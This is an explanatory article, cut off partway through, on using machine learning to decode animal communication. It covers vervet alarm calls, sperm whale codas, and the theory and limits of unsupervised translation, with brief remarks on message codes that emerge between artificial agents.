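# Decoding animal communication with machine learning, and what it implies for codes invented by AI agents

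## What it means to decode a communication system

In animal communication, a sender produces a signal, such as a sound or a gesture, and a receiver perceives it and may act on it. A repertoire is the set of distinct signal types that a species, a group or an individual uses. Decoding a communication system means finding out what its signals are, what they correlate with in the animals' lives, and how they affect receivers. Biologists have worked on this for decades with recorders, field notes and loudspeakers. Since the late 2010s they have also used machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A few groups now hope to build a program that translates animal calls into English.

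Animal codes are hard to decode mainly because they come with no dictionary and no informant. A linguist who meets an unfamiliar human language can point at a river, ask for the word and try it on another speaker, and eventually someone learns both languages. Nobody has ever been fluent in both English and sperm whale communication, so *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical "mermaid" who is, and defines a good translation as one close to what she would give. Sperm whales navigate by echolocation, listening for the echoes of their own clicks, and English may lack words for whatever they communicate about it, so even the mermaid might have to translate some messages as "(something about echolocation)".

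Another difficulty is that a recording of whales is one long stretch of sound, whereas written English is already divided into words and letters. In *Cetacean Translation Initiative*, a research plan for sperm whales, Andreas, Beguš and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers have to infer the units from the recordings themselves. A unit is any segment that an analysis treats as one item, such as a click, a syllable or a whole call.

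### Structure, information and meaning in an alarm call

"Decoding" covers three questions that need different evidence. The first, about structure, is which differences between signals are regular. The second, about information, is what those differences correlate with in the world. The third, about the signal's meaning for a receiver, is what receivers do when they hear it. Researchers have asked all three questions about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, the textbook case.

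To study the structure of vervet calls, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the acoustic features of recorded calls and used a program to group them by sound alone, without information about what the monkeys were calling about. The calls of East African females fell into four clusters. One held "chirps", which have few, long elements. Two others held high-pitched "chutters" and low-pitched "rraups", both made of many short elements. The fourth lay between chutters and rraups, which shade into each other. So the repertoire has types, but some of them have blurred boundaries.

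Price and colleagues, however, knew what was happening when each call was recorded. They first fitted a statistical rule to the calls that females gave to ground predators such as leopards, to eagles and to snakes, and it assigned 98.7% of 235 calls to the right kind of predator. When they added similar-sounding calls from aggressive encounters within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%. Chirps still occurred almost entirely with ground predators, but females gave chutters both to snakes and in conflicts between groups, and rraups both to eagles and in conflicts. How precisely the calls appear to label predators therefore depends on which situations the researcher includes.

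Information, in this sense, is a statistical link between a signal and something else, whether or not any animal makes use of it. *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication*, a review, puts it in terms of reduced uncertainty, and the barks of South African male vervets show how that works in numbers. Price and colleagues had 243 barks, 159 from encounters with leopards or leopard models and 84 from aggressive encounters. Someone told only that a bark came from this collection would put the chance of a leopard at 65%. The clustering program split the barks into a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched group. Of the lower-pitched barks, 113 out of 142 came from leopard encounters, or 80%. Of the higher-pitched ones it was 46 out of 101, or 46%. The acoustic type of a bark therefore carries some information about leopards, though not much. (The 65% reflects how many barks of each sort the researchers had,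 so the exact figures would shift with another sample.)

In a playback experiment, a researcher broadcasts a signal and measures how animals respond. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys when no predator was around. The monkeys ran into trees on hearing leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms. Such experiments give evidence of meaning for a receiver, which is what the receiver takes from a signal, inferred from how its behaviour depends on that signal.

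Meaning of this kind involves less than people usually expect of a word's meaning. The caller need not intend anything by the call. *From emotional signals to symbols* argues that there is no evidence of callers acting on anything other than fear or anger, even where listeners respond with alarm. The listener's behaviour also fits more than one English translation. A monkey that looks up may have taken the call as "eagle", "danger above" or "look up". Price and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether an eagle alarm refers to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both.

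### Why one answer does not give the next

Researchers can correctly describe the structure of a communication system and still know little about the information it carries. Sperm whales exchange codas, short patterned series of clicks, when they socialise. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, found that codas vary in regular ways that earlier work had missed. Five months later Peele (2024), in *What are animals saying?*, reported that the scientists on the project did not yet know what any of it meant.

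A signal can likewise carry information even when its meaning to a receiver is unknown. *WhaleLM*, a model trained on sperm whale sounds and behaviour, predicted with high accuracy from a sequence of codas what the whales were doing and what they would do next. This shows a statistical link between codas and behaviour, but predictive accuracy alone cannot show whether another whale draws the same conclusion from the same codas.

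One reason for caution is that a microphone and a computer may well pick up differences between signals that the animal misses. In *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, Moore (2025) treats communication as a chain that runs from the sender's vocal apparatus through the surrounding air or water to the receiver's ears. A subtle difference between two signals has no value if the receiver cannot tell them apart.

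Animals can also treat acoustically different calls as similar. Vervets give at least three acoustically different calls during conflicts between groups. In field experiments that Price and colleagues cite, monkeys that had stopped responding to one call type after many repetitions also stopped responding to another, as if the two meant much the same to them. Counting call types by sound here would overestimate the number of distinctions that matter to the listeners.

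### How a machine-learning study works

Many of these studies begin by turning sound into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A whistle appears as a curving line and a click as a thin vertical stripe.

A neural network, a program made of many simple adjustable calculations, can then convert the picture into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that work like coordinates on a map, so sounds that the model represents as similar lie close together. Word embeddings do the same for text, and their distances and directions reflect meaning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", come out close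 to those for "queen". Two whale sounds, however, may be close because they share a meaning, because the same whale made them, or because noise from the same boat is in both recordings.

Models differ in what they learn from. In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answers, called labels, and the program learns to reproduce them. The rule that matched vervet calls to predators was supervised, because researchers labeled each training call with the predator that had prompted it. A model like this, which assigns a signal to one of several categories, is a classifier. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns without labels, as the clustering of vervet calls did. In self-supervised learning, the model learns to predict a hidden part of the input, so the right answers come from the recording itself. Language models learn this way from text, by predicting the next word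 or piece of a word.

A program that is flexible enough can memorise its examples, so researchers train the model on part of the data and score it only on the rest, called the held-out test set. Cross-validation, which Price and colleagues used for the percentages above, repeats this with different portions held out. A well-known problem is that if calls from the same monkey fall on both sides of the split, the model can score well by recognising the monkey. Because their 235 calls came from only 24 females, Price and colleagues ran a further test that controlled for the caller's identity, and the result was still better than chance.

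### The animals, the groups and the data

Project CETI (Cetacean Translation Initiative) is a nonprofit organisation that uses machine learning and robotics to study the sperm whales of Dominica, in the eastern Caribbean. According to Peele, it began when computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser overheard whale recordings from marine biologist David Gruber's office. Many of its early recordings came from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project, which has followed the whales there since 2005.

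Earth Species Project describes a different strategy in *Meet the Researchers Building the Foundations of Animal Language Processing* (2026). It builds general-purpose models meant to work across many species and uses them in projects on particular ones. Aza Raskin of the project told Scientific American, in *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals*, that "the door has been opened" to decoding languages nobody yet knows how to decode. His colleague Katherine Zacarian, in Nautilus' *AI could help humans understand animals*, compared the technology to a microscope or a telescope and did not expect a Rosetta Stone for all species.

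Much of the data used to train or test these programs comes from long studies of single populations. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, describes a team that has studied the resident bottlenose dolphins of Sarasota Bay, Florida, for decades and has logged more than 250 signature whistles, the calls individual dolphins use to identify themselves. Elephants and marmosets also have calls for particular individuals. Julie Elie, at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, for more than a decade. Greenwood (2026), in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds*, puts their repertoire at roughly 11 call types.

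These datasets are small by the standards of machine learning. In 2021, Andreas and colleagues compared the training data for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with the sperm whale data used in an early machine-learning study. GPT-3 had trained on more than 100 billion data points (words and pieces of words), while the whale dataset contained fewer than 10,000 coda clicks, a ratio of more than ten million to one. Andreas and colleagues grant that a click and a piece of a word are hard to compare, and both figures have since grown. By 2024, according to Peele, the project had catalogued thousands of codas from thousands of hours of recordings. That is still tiny compared with the text used to train a language model, and self-supervised learning, the method that needs no labels, depends most on the quantity of data.

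### Three views of how to proceed

Forecasts differ widely. In November 2026 Pilcher wrote that science was "on the cusp" of meaningful conversation with animals, while Euronews' *Can AI help us talk to animals?* (2026) called translation a distant prospect. The forecasts reflect three views of where the work should start.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a program might learn to translate from recordings alone, without examples paired with translations, if the animals' system is complex enough and the program can estimate well how plausible a translation is. Sharma and colleagues' work on codas reflects the view that researchers should describe the units and how they combine before studying meaning. Others would start from behaviour because decoding a conversation requires knowing who talks to whom and in what conditions, as the bat researcher Sonja Vernes says in the University of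 St Andrews' *The code breakers*.

These views overlap. Goldwasser and Sharma both signed the 2021 plan for sperm whales, which starts with finding units, moves on to grammar and meaning, and ends with playback at sea. The views differ on how much each kind of evidence can show without the others. Yovel and Rechavi (2023), in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, are skeptical. They write that a program can generate new animal sounds, but that it is very hard to determine the context those sounds belong to, and that people will always judge that context through human senses and concerns.

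Artificial agents that train together on a task can develop their own message code, known as emergent communication, which also comes without a dictionary. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated such codes into English without paired examples; two of them, Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, had also worked on the whale theory. The vervet distinctions also apply to these codes. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models that send each other numbers while playing games, points out that structured messages are not communication unless the receiver's actions depend on them.

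## The case for translating from recordings alone

Goldwasser and colleagues hope to translate animal communication from recordings alone because a similar approach has worked for human languages. Since 2017, programs have learned to translate between French and English from two separate collections of text, one in each language, with no sentence matched to its translation. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) begin *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* by remarking that this seems impossible. The approach works for some pairs of languages and fails for others, and the reasons bear directly on whether it could work for whales.

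### Translating between human languages without a dictionary

Early attempts treated the foreign language as a cipher to crack. Newer ones start from word embeddings, which map each language by placing words like "cat" and "dog" close together because similar words surround them. Each map's orientation is arbitrary, but in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the maps have similar shapes, even for languages as different as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to work out how to lay one map over another.

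Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, aligned the Spanish and English maps without word pairs by using two competing programs. One rotated the Spanish map, and the other classified single points as coming from either the rotated Spanish map or the English one. The first program kept adjusting the rotation until the second could no longer tell the two maps apart. Words that were then each other's nearest neighbours formed a provisional dictionary, from which the researchers computed a more exact rotation. In a test on 1,500 Spanish words, with 200,000 English words to choose from, the method's first choice was correct 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a similar method that started from a real dictionary. From English to Chinese, the figures were 32.5% without a dictionary and 42.7% with one.

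Translating sentences rather than single words requires a further technique, back-translation, which *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) describes. The program learns what normal sentences look like in each language and builds two crude translators, one for each direction. It turns a real French sentence into crude English, then trains the English-to-French translator to recover the original. Because the original French is real, the translator gets better at producing French even though the English is poor. Its improved French then helps train the French-to-English translator, and the program alternates between the two for many rounds.

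The first crude translators have to be good enough to build on. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) reports BLEU scores of 25 to 27 between English and French when the program started from either word-by-word translations or aligned embeddings, and about 9 when it had neither. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

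Results improved quickly. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reported 15.56 BLEU from French to English. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) reported 22.5 from English to German, half a point above the program that had won a 2014 competition on the same task using paired sentences.

### Distant languages and different subjects

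French, German and Spanish are easy cases, because they are close relatives of English or have borrowed heavily from the same sources. Søgaard and colleagues checked whether the maps really do have the same shape. They took small samples of common English nouns and their Spanish translations, linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks. Only one sample in ten matched. Then they ran Conneau and colleagues' method on languages it had not been tried on. It found the right Spanish word for 82% of English words, but the right Finnish or Estonian word for fewer than one in a thousand. A much larger Finnish collection, of 1.7 billion words, made no difference. Yet between Finnish and Estonian, which are related, accuracy was about 30%, so the trouble lay in the pairing with English. (In roughly one run in ten the method did work for Finnish and Estonian, so a usable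 alignment existed and the training usually missed it.)

Unsupervised translation of whole sentences follows the same pattern. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) reports BLEU scores of 23.8 for translation into English from German, 1.5 from Chinese and 0.6 from Gujarati.

A difference in subject matter does just as much damage, and for whales it is the greater worry. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020) trained systems on United Nations documents in both languages, which scored 27.0 from French to English and 21.2 from Russian to English. When they kept the French or Russian UN documents but used English from general web pages, the scores fell to 3.9 and 0.7. Systems trained on web pages in both languages worked tolerably well, so the web text itself was not the problem. Chance also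 played a part, since a second run of the mismatched French system scored 17.4.

Kim and colleagues found that even the decade the text comes from matters. Their English-to-Chinese system scored 1.9 when trained on English news from 2014 to 2017 and 28.6 million sentences of Chinese news from 1995 to 2008. It scored 15.1 when the Chinese news came from 2008 to 2018, even though there were only 1.7 million sentences of it.

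French and English speakers write about the same elections, football matches and recipes. Sperm whales don't exchange codas about these subjects, and people have written very little about what it is like to hunt squid in the dark by echo. If UN French and web English are too far apart for these methods, using them to translate codas into English looks hopeless.

A subtler problem is that a program can confuse words that appear in similar contexts. One of Kim and colleagues' systems translated a German headline about four maps of Munich as one about eight things. The system had learned that *vier* was a number, but "four" and "eight" appear among the same surrounding words, so it could not tell from the text which number *vier* was. Back-translation cannot correct this error, because a program that turns *vier* into "eight" and "eight" back into *vier* still recovers the original. Kim and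 colleagues point out that, in principle, any one-to-one mapping between sentences would satisfy the training objective. By the same reasoning, a program that translated every vervet eagle alarm as "snake" and every snake alarm as "eagle" would satisfy it too.

Today's language models translate far better than any of these programs, but they are weak evidence that translation is possible without paired examples. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes their ability to "incidental bilingualism", meaning bilingual text that happens to be in the training data. No such text exists for sperm whale communication. Research on translation without paired examples continues, with modest gains. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) improved on a single system by an average of 1.7 points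 when translating out of English and 0.67 when translating into it, on a score based on shared strings of characters.

The best recent support comes from aligning AI models with each other. Different models embed the same English text differently, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to convert one model's embeddings into another's without using any text that both models had processed. They then tested how often each converted embedding could be matched to its true counterpart among 8,192 candidates. On text like the training text, the top choice was right between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, it was right less than 15% of the time for several pairs, and 1% for one of them. The conditions were very favourable, because both models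 in every pair had learned from human text and the samples used to train the system came from the same collection for both models.

Jha and colleagues started from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained on different data converge on one shared model of reality. If it held for a network trained on whale sounds, that network's map might line up with an English one. A single rotation can carry one whole map onto another only if their overall layouts match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate the convergence of larger networks. After they corrected for this, the networks still tended to place the same items close together, but most of the apparent similarity in overall layout disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the question of overall layout as open.

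### Replacing similarity with plausibility

Goldwasser and colleagues accept that whale messages will not resemble ordinary English in subject or structure. Their main change is to require only that the translations be plausible English, rather than resemble a typical sample of it. The translations may cover only a small part of what English can sensibly express.

The goal is to match the translations of the hypothetical mermaid. The program chooses from a family of candidate translators, each of which turns each source text into a different English text. It compares the candidates using a prior, which scores how plausible any English text is as a translation. The program chooses by maximum likelihood: it runs every candidate on all the recorded texts, multiplies the plausibility scores of that candidate's outputs, and keeps the candidate with the highest product. That translator's error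 is the share of source texts it translates differently from the mermaid.

Translating from recordings alone relies mainly on a prior, an estimate of how plausible each possible translation is, and a language model can supply it. Goldwasser and colleagues used GPT-3 to compare two grammatical sentences, one in which a calf nursed from its mother and one in which it nursed from its father. GPT-3 rated the mother version more than 1,000 times as likely. A language model's scores therefore reflect facts about the world as well as grammar.

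Scores of this kind can expose a translator that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a whale has come back from a reef and reports a lot of sea turtles there. A translator that writes "ocean basin" in the first paragraph and "reef" in the second produces an incoherent text, which GPT-3 rated about 10,000 times less likely than a coherent one. A translator that writes "basin" throughout is consistent, but it puts the turtles in the deep ocean, where they do not live, so the score still drops. It could also change the turtles into something else, but that would make other texts less plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, over enough texts, such problems will expose a badly wrong translator.

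They also propose handling the difference in subject matter by telling the language model who is speaking. Without this context, GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid." After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger sentence. A longer introduction could include background knowledge. If whales turned out to measure time in naps, a sentence explaining this would make "I just dove for 6 naps" a reasonable translation.

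### Who eats whom

Goldwasser and colleagues give a small example in Welsh. A reader who knows no Welsh has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). The reader also has three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does. Apart from the verb, *eog* is the only word that appears with *siarc*, as "salmon" is with "sharks", so *eog* matches "salmon" and *bennog* is left for "herring". Welsh puts the verb first, but it does so consistently. The argument doesn't use the resemblance between *siarc* and "shark".

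In the mathematical version, each animal is a node in a network and each fact is an arrow from eater to eaten. There are 24 ways to assign the three Welsh animals to three of the four English ones. Only the correct assignment turns all three Welsh sentences into English facts. Without *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, the *vier* problem would recur, because two assignments would survive. The Welsh chain could run from shark to salmon to herring, or from salmon to herring to mysidacea.

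The theorem extends this to large random networks in which the two languages only partly agree. With at least 99% probability, the translator that maximum likelihood selects has an error of at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) ).

Here n is the number of nodes in the English network, and r is the number in the source network, whose nodes correspond to an unknown subset of the English ones. The average number of links per node is d, a rough measure of how complex the language is, and m is the number of recorded source sentences. The agreement between the two networks is α. For each possible fact about the shared nodes, the source network copies the English one with probability α, and otherwise a biased coin flip determines whether it includes the fact. The O means the formula omits a constant factor.

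The term containing m shrinks as recordings accumulate. The other term, log n / (α²d), does not, so it limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee however long anyone records. If n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the natural logarithm of n is about 9.2, and this term is 0.037 when α = 0.5, an error of about 4%. When α = 0.1, it is 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing. Because α is squared, a fivefold loss of common ground makes this term 25 times as large, and only a language 25 times as richly connected could make up for it. A more complex language is easier to translate in the sense that a larger d reduces this error.

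These figures leave out a constant factor of 64 in the full theorem, which also replaces d with the number of links per node in the source network. If the source network is as large as the English one, the 4% becomes roughly 290%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so at this size the theorem guarantees nothing, even with α = 0.5. The theorem gives an upper limit, and the true error could be far lower. It supports the direction of the effect but doesn't predict the error rate for whales.

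### Ruling out nonsense

The Welsh example depends on compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Goldwasser and colleagues' other model does not require it. In that model, texts have no internal structure, and the two languages share only the fact that some things make no sense in either, such as their example "I died 3 times tomorrow". A fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense of this kind, and the correct translation of a real message is never nonsense.

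Each recorded message then tests every candidate translator. A wrong candidate that scatters messages at random over English has a chance of 1 − α of surviving one message, and (1 − α)^m of surviving m of them. With 100,000 candidates and half of all texts nonsense, 20 messages would be expected to leave less than one wrong candidate. If only a tenth of texts are nonsense, two or three would still be standing after 100 messages. The general bound on the error is

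O( ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) ),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. More candidates mean more ways to be wrong. The minimum is there because hearing the same few messages again and again rules out nothing new. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower limit, so for some families of translators no method could do much better.

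The dependence on m is much the same as in ordinary supervised learning. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that translating whale communication might need about as much data as supervised translation does. The 2021 plan for sperm whales proposed training a language model on whale sounds, which would take far more data. Translation would need less because the translator only has to learn how to render the words, while the prior supplies background knowledge, such as the fact that calves nurse from their mothers.

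Results with human languages have been much less encouraging. In Kim and colleagues' German–English experiments, a system trained on 50,000 paired sentences, with some back-translation, beat one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language. Computing limits may explain part of this gap between theory and practice. The theorems concern a program that can compare every candidate, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether any efficient method exists.

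In their experiments with the network model, they used r = 9 source nodes, n = 10 English nodes and a d of about 5. Even networks this small give more than 3.6 million candidate translators, which they searched by brute force for the best one. They ran each setting 20 times with different random networks. Error fell as α rose and as the number of sentences increased. In a separate test with α fixed at 0.5, they varied the source network from 1 node to 10, and larger networks were easier to translate. For the nonsense model, they used 100,000 source texts, a million English texts and 100,000 random candidates, one of them correct. Error again fell with more messages and with more nonsense to rule out.

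All of this data was synthetic, generated by the same random models that the theorems describe. The experiments confirm the predicted behavior even at sizes where the theorems guarantee nothing, but they cannot show that any animal's communication resembles the models. Levy and colleagues have since tried unsupervised translation on codes invented by artificial agents, but those agents were describing things that people also describe.

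### Do the assumptions hold for any animal?

The complexity assumption has the most support. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work on several animals whose communication is compositional, and Sharma and colleagues' findings on codas suggest that sperm whale communication is complex too. But in the network theorem, complexity means that each item takes part in many different facts, not that there are many distinguishable signals. Whales could have thousands of distinct codas and use each in only one way, in which case there would be no network of connected facts to expose a false translation.

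For species with small repertoires, the theory itself suggests that recordings will not be enough. Suppose each of the zebra finch's 11 or so call types is a node and half of all possible links between them are allowed. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the part of the bound that more recordings cannot reduce is about 6.7, or 670%, before the factor of 64. Vervet monkeys illustrate the problem. If they mostly give alarm calls singly, swapping "eagle" and "snake" throughout the translation produces equally sensible English, and only someone who saw the eagle could tell that it was wrong.

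Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the source arrives as text. For whales, someone must first divide the sound into units, and mistakes at this step do more harm than noise. Suppose a transcriber of Welsh spelled *siarc* (shark) in two different ways depending on who was speaking. The translator would have to find a different English animal for each spelling, so no candidate in the family could be right. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that avoids this problem by taking raw audio and discarding what does not matter. It needs a penalty for discarding too much, because otherwise the program could translate every recording as a highly plausible phrase such as "Hello".

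The argument also requires the mermaid's translator to be among the candidates, which no recording can confirm. Vervets give some reason to doubt it, because they seem to treat some acoustically different calls as equivalent, while every candidate must give different texts different translations. There may also be no single correct English version of a call, as with the vervets' eagle alarm. Goldwasser and colleagues can count near-synonyms as small errors, but this still assumes that a correct translation exists.

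The prior is the weakest point. The theorems hold only if it gives some probability to everything the whales would express, and both models assume that English can express everything the source language can. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the case of partial overlap to future work. A language model has learned from catalogues of marine species and books about whales, so it may well be a decent prior for messages about food, depth and predators. On what matters between two whales, its training data contain only people's guesses. Maximum likelihood favors the translator whose output is most like human writing about whales. If real whales often surprise us, the correct translator will score lower for it, and a wrong one that produces familiar whale stories could score higher.

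Nor would success be easy to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent translations, consistent with each other over time, would be a good sign. They also describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. (One proposed check asks whether translations make more sense in their original order than when shuffled.)

Sound alone is cheaper to collect than sound with video. If sound recordings could be enough for translation, Goldwasser and colleagues write, it would make sense to put more effort into collecting them. Project CETI, however, records behaviour as well as sound. Its underwater microphones cover an area of 20 by 20 kilometres off Dominica and collect more than three terabytes a month, while drones, swimming robots and tags on the whales record what the animals are doing.

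## The case for describing structure first: sperm whale codas

The translator that Goldwasser and colleagues propose needs an accurate transcript of the whales' sounds. Researchers who want to describe structure first would work out, as far as they can, which differences between codas belong in that transcript before guessing at meanings. Gašper Beguš, who leads Project CETI's linguistics work, says of the whales that "we're writing down all the rules that exist" (Kemeny, 2026, *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*).

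Researchers also have practical reasons to describe structure before running playback experiments. Sharma and colleagues point out that a good experiment needs sounds that differ in only one known respect, and that making them requires knowing how codas vary. They also worry that playing badly chosen sounds to the whales off Dominica could have lasting effects on an extremely vulnerable population.

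### Clicks, codas and clans

A sperm whale clicks by forcing air through a pair of "phonic lips" in its nose, which vibrate much as human vocal folds do. The sound then bounces between air sacs at either end of the spermaceti organ, the huge oil-filled structure in the whale's head, so each click is a rapid series of pulses. In *Off-axis effects on the multi-pulse structure of sperm whale coda clicks*, Schulz, Whitehead and Rendell (2009) note that echolocation clicks lose their clear pulses when the microphone is away from the whale's long axis, and they used an array of underwater microphones to study whether the same is true of coda clicks.

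A coda has between 3 and 40 clicks and usually lasts less than two seconds. Whales exchange codas between long foraging dives, often taking turns or calling at the same time. Biologists name coda types by the number and timing of the clicks. A 1+1+3 is two slow clicks followed by three quick ones, a 5R1 is five evenly spaced clicks in a short coda, and a 9i is nine clicks with increasingly long gaps between them.

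Females and their young live in stable families linked through the mothers. These families belong to larger clans, each with its own dialect of codas. Young whales seem to learn the dialect from other whales. Two clans can share the same waters without mixing. Worldwide, biologists have described about 150 coda types, 21 of them in the Caribbean.

Codas convey identity more clearly than anything else, but even that depends on the coda type. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the 1+1+3 coda, the favourite of the largest clan off Dominica, did not reliably distinguish individuals within the same family. If every whale in a clan repeats the same few codas, it seems natural to read them as a clan badge. But Sharma and colleagues found it odd that animals with such a complicated social life should have only 21 things to "say", so they looked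 for structure that the list of types had hidden.

### Four features in place of 21 types

Sharma and colleagues used 8,719 codas from that clan, which has about 400 members. The Dominica Sperm Whale Project had recorded them between 2005 and 2018 from at least 60 whales, and people had marked the time of every click by hand. To study who followed whom, they used a subset of 3,948 codas recorded by suction-cup tags on the whales, for which the order and the caller were known. The analysis left out codas of more than 10 clicks, which are less than 5% of the total.

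Much of the work relies on a new way of plotting a conversation. The horizontal axis shows when each click occurs, and the vertical axis shows the time since the start of its coda, so each coda appears as a column of dots. Lines join the matching dots in neighbouring columns. These lines are level if a whale repeats a coda exactly, rise if its codas get longer, and fall if they get shorter.

**Rhythm** is the pattern of gaps between clicks, with each gap divided by the coda's total duration. For example, an invented 1+1+3 coda with gaps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 seconds has the same rhythm as one with gaps of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, because the gaps in both are a third, a third, a sixth and a sixth of the total. Sharma and colleagues adopted 18 rhythm types from earlier work. *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication*, which transcribed five whale recordings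 into musical notation, found that codas fit simple subdivisions of a beat far better than random clicks do.

A coda's **tempo** is the category its total duration falls into. Durations cluster around five values, so the two invented codas above, at 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, could have different tempos even though they share a rhythm. The old coda types mixed rhythm and tempo.

**Rubato**, a term borrowed from music, is the gradual change in duration that remains within a single rhythm and tempo. Successive codas from one whale differed by 0.05 seconds on average, against 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. The drift also tends to keep going in one direction, with a correlation of 0.57 between one change in duration and the next. That is more striking than it looks, because independent variation around a fixed length would give a correlation of about −0.5. (After an unusually long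 coda, the next would normally be shorter.)

Whales also match the duration of each other's codas. Overlapping codas from two whales differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same type. This difference is small, but it is some of the best evidence that whales hear and use a feature that people had dismissed as noise. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* similarly reports that one whale's next coda was partly predictable from up to 10 preceding codas by its partner, with duration among the useful features. However, neither analysis can rule out that two whales that were both winding down might converge without listening to each other.

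**Ornamentation** is an extra click at the end of a coda. Sharma and colleagues count the final click as an ornament if the coda has one more click than its nearest neighbour within ten seconds. Ornaments occur in 4% of codas. Without the extra click, these codas resemble their neighbours more than the intact codas resemble others with the same number of clicks. This supports treating the click as an addition to a familiar pattern.

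Ornamented codas are more common at the beginnings and ends of a whale's calling sequences. The odds that another whale joins in, pauses or falls silent are about 1.56 times higher just after an ornamented coda than after a plain one. The ornament may be a signal for managing the conversation, but the same statistics would appear if whales added a click as an exchange broke up, for whatever reason, and no other whale paid attention to it.

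### How many different codas are there?

A coda has one of 18 rhythms and one of five tempos, with or without an ornament, and its duration can be rising, falling or steady. If these features combined freely, there would be 540 combinations. At least 143 occur frequently in the recordings.

Sharma and colleagues describe rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornaments as "freely combined", which slightly overstates their findings. Some rhythms occur with only one tempo, and only 22% of the rhythm and tempo combinations can appear both with and without rubato and ornaments. They reply, correctly, that human languages also have gaps. English, for example, uses only some of the sounds that a human mouth can make.

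The larger inventory means that a coda could carry more information. Choosing among 21 equally likely types conveys about 4.4 bits, and choosing among 540 conveys about 9.1, which is why Sharma and colleagues estimate that the capacity could be up to twice the old figure. But real codas are far from equally likely. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) report that the two most common types make up 65% of all recorded codas. That alone limits the old system to about 3 bits per coda, and the same unevenness must lower the new figure too.

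A count based on sound may also exceed the number of differences that matter to listeners, as with the vervets' conflict calls. Sorting recordings of people saying "hello" by pitch, speed, loudness and hoarseness could give hundreds of combinations, but not hundreds of messages. A computer can distinguish all 143 combinations, and the evidence on matching suggests that whales distinguish some of them, but how many is unknown.

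### How a neural network pointed to the sound of the clicks

All four features concern the number and timing of clicks, as did nearly all earlier work on codas. But two codas with identical timing can sound different if the clicks themselves differ. Beguš, Leban and Gero got a hint that this might matter from a neural network they trained to imitate whales.

They used a generative adversarial network, which relies on the same kind of contest that Conneau and colleagues used to align word maps. A generator turns random numbers into sound, while a discriminator is trained to tell that sound from real codas. Their version, fiwGAN, gives the generator five extra inputs, each set to 0 or 1, and adds another network that is trained to recover those five bits from the sound alone. The generator therefore has to produce codas that pass as real and also encode the five bits. Five bits can hold very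 little information, so the idea is that training will tie them to properties that are important for making convincing codas.

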